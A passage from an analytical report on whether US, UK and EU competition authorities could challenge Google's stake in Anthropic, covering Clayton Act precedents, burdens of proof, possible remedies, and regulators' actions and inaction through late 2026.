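Google, like du Pont, owns part of a large customer. But Google accounts for only about 14% of Anthropic's long-term compute and infrastructure commitments, so other suppliers have most of that business. Du Pont could also vote its shares and had close ties to General Motors' board. The du Pont case strongly supports the government's ability to challenge Google's stake years from now, but these differences make it much weaker support for a ruling against Google.

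A later case involved a stake without voting rights. Dairy Farmers of America, a milk cooperative, held stakes in two competing dairies and had given up its votes in one. A trial judge dismissed the government's case because the cooperative did not control that dairy. In 2005 a federal appeals court revived the case, ruling that a stake can violate Section 7 without giving its owner control, and the cooperative later agreed to sell the stake. But the harm was much easier to show than it would be among AI developers, because the two dairies were often the only bidders for school milk contracts in parts of Kentucky and Tennessee.

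Waiting can also weaken the government's case. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled against the FTC in its case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp more than a decade earlier. The judge accepted that Meta might once have had a monopoly but found that the FTC had not proved it still had one, partly because TikTok had become a major competitor. The legal test was different because that was a monopolisation case, but AI markets change at least as quickly as social media.

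Section 8 of the Clayton Act separately bans the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies above certain sizes. The FTC adjusts these size thresholds every year (Steptoe, *The FTC Updates Size-of-Transaction Thresholds and Filing Fees for Premerger Notification Filings*). Google has no seat on Anthropic's board, so its stake does not break this rule.

### What would the government have to prove?

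The government would first have to define a market in which the stake could harm competition. Courts often ask whether a single company selling every product in the proposed market could profitably raise prices by about 5%. If too many customers would switch to something else, the market is too narrow.

The choice of market could decide the case. If the market were all chatbots, OpenAI's large share would make Google's link to Anthropic look minor. The government would do better with a narrower market, such as models for writing software, but it would have to show that developers could not easily switch to models outside that market. Under O'Brien and Salop's formula, a stake of 13.25% reaches the agencies' 100-point threshold for full mergers only if Gemini and Claude each have about 27.5% of the market, or an equivalent combination. Even then, a judge might not presume harm from a partial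 stake.

The government would then have to show that the effect of the purchases "may be" to lessen competition substantially. That standard requires a reasonable probability of harm, so the government would not need to wait for prices to rise. Google could respond with evidence that competition remained strong or that its money had made Anthropic a better competitor. The government would have the final burden of persuading the judge.

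The government would have little trouble proving that the two companies compete, since Anthropic names Google as a competitor. The value of the stake, about $147 billion at the offer price, would also help the government's case.

The best evidence would be a document showing that Google had held Gemini back to protect its investment. The FTC staff report describes unnamed executives who did not want to "double-spend" on AI. If those executives worked for Google and then cut a Gemini project, the government would have a much stronger case. The FTC has the original document and knows which company wrote it.

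Google's best evidence is that it has continued to develop Gemini while Anthropic has grown rapidly. That growth makes serious harm more difficult to demonstrate, but it does not prove the stake is harmless, because the two companies might have competed even harder without it. Google could also cite Judge Mehta's finding that AI was "highly competitive", though it would not bind another judge in a case about a different market.

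In March 2025 the Justice Department told a court that making Google sell its AI stakes could have unintended consequences, which would also help Google defend the investment. The department could now argue that the stake is worth far more and that Anthropic no longer needs protection from a sale, but Google would certainly ask it to explain the change in position.

### What could a judge order?

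When a share purchase is illegal, courts usually order the buyer to sell the shares. After the 1957 ruling, a trial judge let du Pont keep its General Motors shares but took away most of its power to vote them. The Supreme Court rejected that in 1961 and ordered du Pont to sell, so Google could not assume that a judge would let it keep an illegal stake just because the shares have no votes.

A partial sale is also possible. In 2003 the Justice Department let the broadcaster Univision buy a radio company on condition that it cut its roughly 30% stake in a competitor, Entravision, to 10% within six years. Univision also had to give up its right to seats on Entravision's board. A similar 10% limit would require Google to sell about a quarter of its Anthropic stake, or roughly $36 billion of shares at the offer price.

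Anthropic's listing has made a sale easier in one respect, because Google could sell gradually on a public market instead of looking for private buyers. But Google's stake is about 1.6 times the number of shares Anthropic sold to the public in November, so selling it all quickly could push the price down sharply. The buyers would generally gain votes, although the founders would keep their majority.

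A judge could also end Google's consultation rights, or stop the staff who handle Anthropic's confidential information from working on Gemini. These measures would address Google's influence over Anthropic and its use of Anthropic's information, but not its financial interest in the company. Selling the shares would end that interest but leave Anthropic's compute contract with Google in place. To change the contract as well, the government would have to show that the contract was part of the same harm to competition or broke another antitrust law.

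## How have competition authorities responded since April 2026?

As of 5 December 2026, there was no public sign that any competition authority had reviewed Google's $40 billion commitment to Anthropic, commented on it or declined to comment. Bloomberg Law had reported the commitment on 24 April. Authorities took action involving each company between those dates, but over other matters.

### How good is the evidence of inaction?

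The evidence is limited to a few news and web searches, none of them specifically for action by the European Commission, the Bundeskartellamt or the Justice Department. It does not include up-to-date case registers. The CMA's page on its 2024 inquiry has no entry after December 2024, but the copy consulted dates from January 2026, three months before the commitment.

Even a complete check of the registers could miss an inquiry, because authorities often begin work in private. In 2024 the CMA questioned Google for almost seven weeks before it invited public comments. The FTC opened a separate investigation of Anthropic in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it only on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

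Large inquiries tend to leak because officials have to question competitors and customers. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) cites reports of a Justice Department inquiry into Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those reports appeared within two months of the news of the deal. No similar report about Google's investment has appeared after seven months, so a broad inquiry is unlikely, but an authority could still be sending questions to only Google and Anthropic.

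### What Anthropic told investors

According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic warned in its October prospectus that its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could draw antitrust scrutiny. The warning is not specific to Google's shares. It also covers Broadcom, which mainly supplies and finances equipment, so Anthropic evidently had its commercial contracts in mind as well as its shareholders.

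The wording suggests that Anthropic knew of no competition inquiry into these deals in late October. A company selling shares takes a legal risk if it describes a problem that has already happened as hypothetical. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet for doing this with a security flaw in its Google+ social network. Anthropic also disclosed a demand for information it received from the FTC that month, so it would probably have disclosed a similar demand about competition.

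This evidence may not cover an inquiry in which an authority questioned only Google, as the CMA did at first in 2024, or one that began after Anthropic published the prospectus. Anthropic might also have left out informal questions that it considered too minor to matter to investors.

The prospectus also describes a "joint go-to-market approach" with the three big cloud companies, in which Anthropic contracts directly with customers and pays the cloud company a fee, according to Rijo. An authority might reasonably ask what Google's sales staff learn about Claude's customers through this arrangement, and whether the people who sell Gemini learn it too.

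### Campaign groups and legislators

No campaign group, competitor or legislator is reported to have asked an authority to investigate the April commitment. The closest thing to such a request is a letter that civil society organisations sent to the FTC on 21 August, Demand Progress Education Fund's *AI Industry's "Hoard-and-Destroy" Practice of Bulk Acquiring and Destroying Physical Books* (2026). The organisations accused leading AI companies of "forming exclusive and preferential partnerships" with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to secure scarce computing power.

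They raised the partnerships only as background. They wanted the FTC to investigate the practice of buying books in bulk, scanning them to train AI models and destroying the originals, which Anthropic had done with millions of books. They suggested that the FTC use Section 6(b), the power it had used for its earlier study of AI partnerships. Their complaint about computing power was that AI developers benefit from these partnerships at the expense of other developers, not that Google might gain influence over Anthropic.

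Several US senators wrote letters about AI companies in early October, but none of the letters was about who owns Anthropic. Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, both Democrats, asked Trump administration officials whether lobbying by technology companies had weakened the government's rules for testing AI models, according to 李, in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*. They asked for records of the companies' meetings with officials by 19 October. Bernie Moreno, a Republican, complained to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company was selling shares to the public while warning that its technology might wipe out humanity.

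### Actions on other subjects

Several official actions since April could look like a response to Google's investment because they involve Google, Anthropic or both:

| Date in 2026 | Action | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 17 June | CMA imposes requirements on Google | Search |
| July | EU fines Alphabet €890 million | Search results and app developers |
| July | Swiss authority investigates Google | Choice of search engine on Android phones |
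| 15 September | FTC chairman criticises requests for antitrust exemptions | Coordination between AI companies |
| 23 September | CMA revises its proposals for Google | Choice of search service |
| 30 September | FTC confirms an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and others | Risks to consumers |
| 26 October | FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives | Same investigation |
| Reported 2 November | Turkey's competition authority investigates Google | AI features |
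| Reported 4 December | Anthropic and OpenAI expected to face EU investigative steps | Incidents disclosed over the summer |

In October the FTC sent Anthropic a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for information similar to a subpoena. Anthropic told investors that the demand covered consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026). The FTC's investigation is the easiest to mistake for an antitrust case because the agency enforces both competition and consumer protection law.

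*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that the FTC had sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of about 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency was using its power to investigate unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. It then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the day the company began presenting its shares to investors. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had also received such demands.

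Nothing in these accounts concerns Google's shares, its consultation rights or its cloud contract. OpenAI received a similar demand although Google is not a main investor in it, which also suggests that the FTC was interested in how AI models behave, not in Google's investments.

The reported EU steps are also about safety. They follow incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed over the summer, according to the Cyprus News Agency (ΚΥΠΕ) report *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026), which cites Bloomberg News.

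### The lawsuit over slowing AI

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September, alleging that the companies agreed to slow down improvements to their competing AI products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* are suing under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. They want an injunction and triple damages, and they hope to represent other consumers in a class action.

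Their case is built around a series of public statements in September:

1. Amodei published an essay on slowing the pace of AI development. He wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety.
2. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or new legislation.
3. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for several weeks.

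The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and OpenAI's response as an acceptance. They also argue that asking for a waiver proves the companies knew their conduct was risky under antitrust law. But a company might ask for a waiver to avoid breaking the law.

Google's stake does not appear to be central to the lawsuit. Neither Stan nor Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* mentions it, though both are only summaries and the complaint may still refer to it. Stan reported that the plaintiffs took all their facts from press reports or public statements by named executives and had no internal documents.

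The plaintiffs could still use the stake as evidence of motive. If a slowdown spared Anthropic from competition and raised its profits, Google would gain as a shareholder as well as a competitor. But motive alone would not prove an agreement, and the plaintiffs would have the same case if Google owned no Anthropic shares. The lawsuit could matter more to regulators if it gets far enough for the plaintiffs to obtain internal documents, which might show how Google and Anthropic deal with each other in private.

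US officials have been sceptical of an antitrust waiver for AI companies. On 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He described this as a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. In October, the administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", a reference to business advantages that keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

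These remarks concern cooperation between AI companies, not investments, but they matter indirectly because an official who distrusts private talks between Anthropic and Google might also worry that Google's consultation rights give the companies another channel for such talks. No official has publicly made that connection.

### Google's other regulatory cases

The CMA acted against Google throughout this period under the digital markets rules that come with strategic market status, not under merger law. On 3 June it gave publishers the power to keep their content out of AI features in Google's search results. On 17 June it added requirements on fair ranking and on letting users move their data, according to a CMA press release (2026).

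The CMA's proposals of 23 September could help Anthropic. Google would have to let people in the UK choose a search service when they first use an Android phone or open Chrome, then ask them again every year. AI assistants could appear among the choices if they met technical and security requirements. The CMA gave ChatGPT and Perplexity as examples of services people now use for search, and Claude might qualify too. The CMA accepted comments until 9 October and expected to decide by the end of the year.

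If Claude appeared on these screens, it would compete more directly with Google's search engine, and Google would recover a little over 13% of any profit that Anthropic made from customers who switched. The CMA's proposals limit how Google can use its control of Android and Chrome, whatever shares it owns, and do not address its financial link to Anthropic.

The CMA began its work on Google's mobile platform well before the investment. It published the final version of Google's commitments on 1 April 2026, about three weeks before the Anthropic announcement, according to AiSeek.

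Other authorities were also dealing with Google's older businesses. The EU fined Google €890 million in July for favouring its own services in search results and for stopping app developers from directing users to cheaper options, according to Law360's *Google Fined €890M By EU For Restricting Competition*. The Swiss competition authority opened its inquiry after Google removed a screen that let Android users choose a search engine, according to AFP's *Swiss probe Google dropping search choice on Android phones* (2026). The Turkish investigation, reported in Antitrust Intelligence's *Turkish Regulatory Pressure Mounts Over Google’s AI Features* (2026), concerns AI, but in Google's own products.

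### Why might authorities have left the investment alone?

No authority has explained its silence, so any account of the reasons is partly inference, though some of the underlying facts are well documented.

Limited jurisdiction is the best explanation for the apparent inaction in Europe. The CMA found in 2024 that Google lacked material influence over Anthropic, and EU merger law applies to a stake only if it gives the investor control. It is an inference that officials looked at the 2026 investment and reached the same conclusion. The CMA may also still have time to act, because it could argue that its deadline runs until March 2027.

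US agencies have been silent even though Section 7 covers non-voting shares and so gives them jurisdiction. Google probably did not have to file a merger notification, so no waiting period forced the agencies to decide whether to investigate. Colorado and Washington now require companies to file parallel notifications with the state for certain deals, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026), but if Google did not have to file federally, it probably did not have to file in those states either. The federal agencies almost certainly knew about the investment anyway because it was widely reported, so the lack of a filing can explain only why they faced no deadline.

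**Enforcement priorities** may matter more in the US. Bologa reports that the FTC is investigating whether the chip designer Arm is using its control of essential processor designs to gain an advantage in data centre chips. The Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face concerns the risk that Hugging Face will favour Nvidia's chips and software. Ten civil society organisations have asked European authorities to investigate the purchase too.

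These cases show that antitrust officials are willing to examine AI companies, so a general reluctance to interfere with AI is a poor explanation. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is easier to act against than Google's investment because Nvidia would control Hugging Face outright. In Europe, though, Hugging Face may be too small for the purchase to qualify for merger review. Its annual revenue is only about $150 million, while EU review normally requires at least two of the companies to have EU turnover above €250 million each. Anthropic is a much bigger business, but Google does not control it.

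Personnel changes may also have played a part. According to Goodwin, Gail Slater announced her departure as head of the Justice Department's antitrust division on 12 February, ten weeks before Google's commitment. In a passage that Bologa quotes, Slater has since warned about a dominant cloud provider favouring its own AI products through pricing, bundling or "preferential access to compute". This is similar to the concern that Google both supplies Anthropic and competes with it. There is no evidence that Slater would have investigated the investment, or that anyone at the department decided against investigating because she had left.

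In March 2025, the Justice Department dropped its proposal to force Google to sell its AI investments. It has not publicly withdrawn its warning about forcing a sale, which gives it another reason for caution.

**Growth policy** is a possible influence in the UK. Documents show that the government wants the CMA's merger powers to be more predictable as part of its plan for economic growth, but no public document links that policy to Google's investment in Anthropic. The policy also has not stopped the CMA from imposing new requirements on Google search. It may still have made the CMA more reluctant to reopen a merger case that it had closed for lack of jurisdiction, but that is speculation.

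The Trump administration's disputes with Anthropic seem to make scrutiny more likely. In February Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The Defense Department also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it for its speech, but an appeals court upheld the label in September. Anthropic told investors that its political position could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

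An administration that wanted to hurt Anthropic would gain little from attacking Google's stake. Google would be the main defendant, and the usual remedy would be to make it sell its shares. Anthropic no longer needs Google's money as it did in 2025, so a sale might cause it only modest harm and would free it from a shareholder that is also a competitor. The August ruling could also help Anthropic argue that a new case was further retaliation. These are inferences from incentives, and there is no public evidence that the disputes have influenced any decision about Google's investment.
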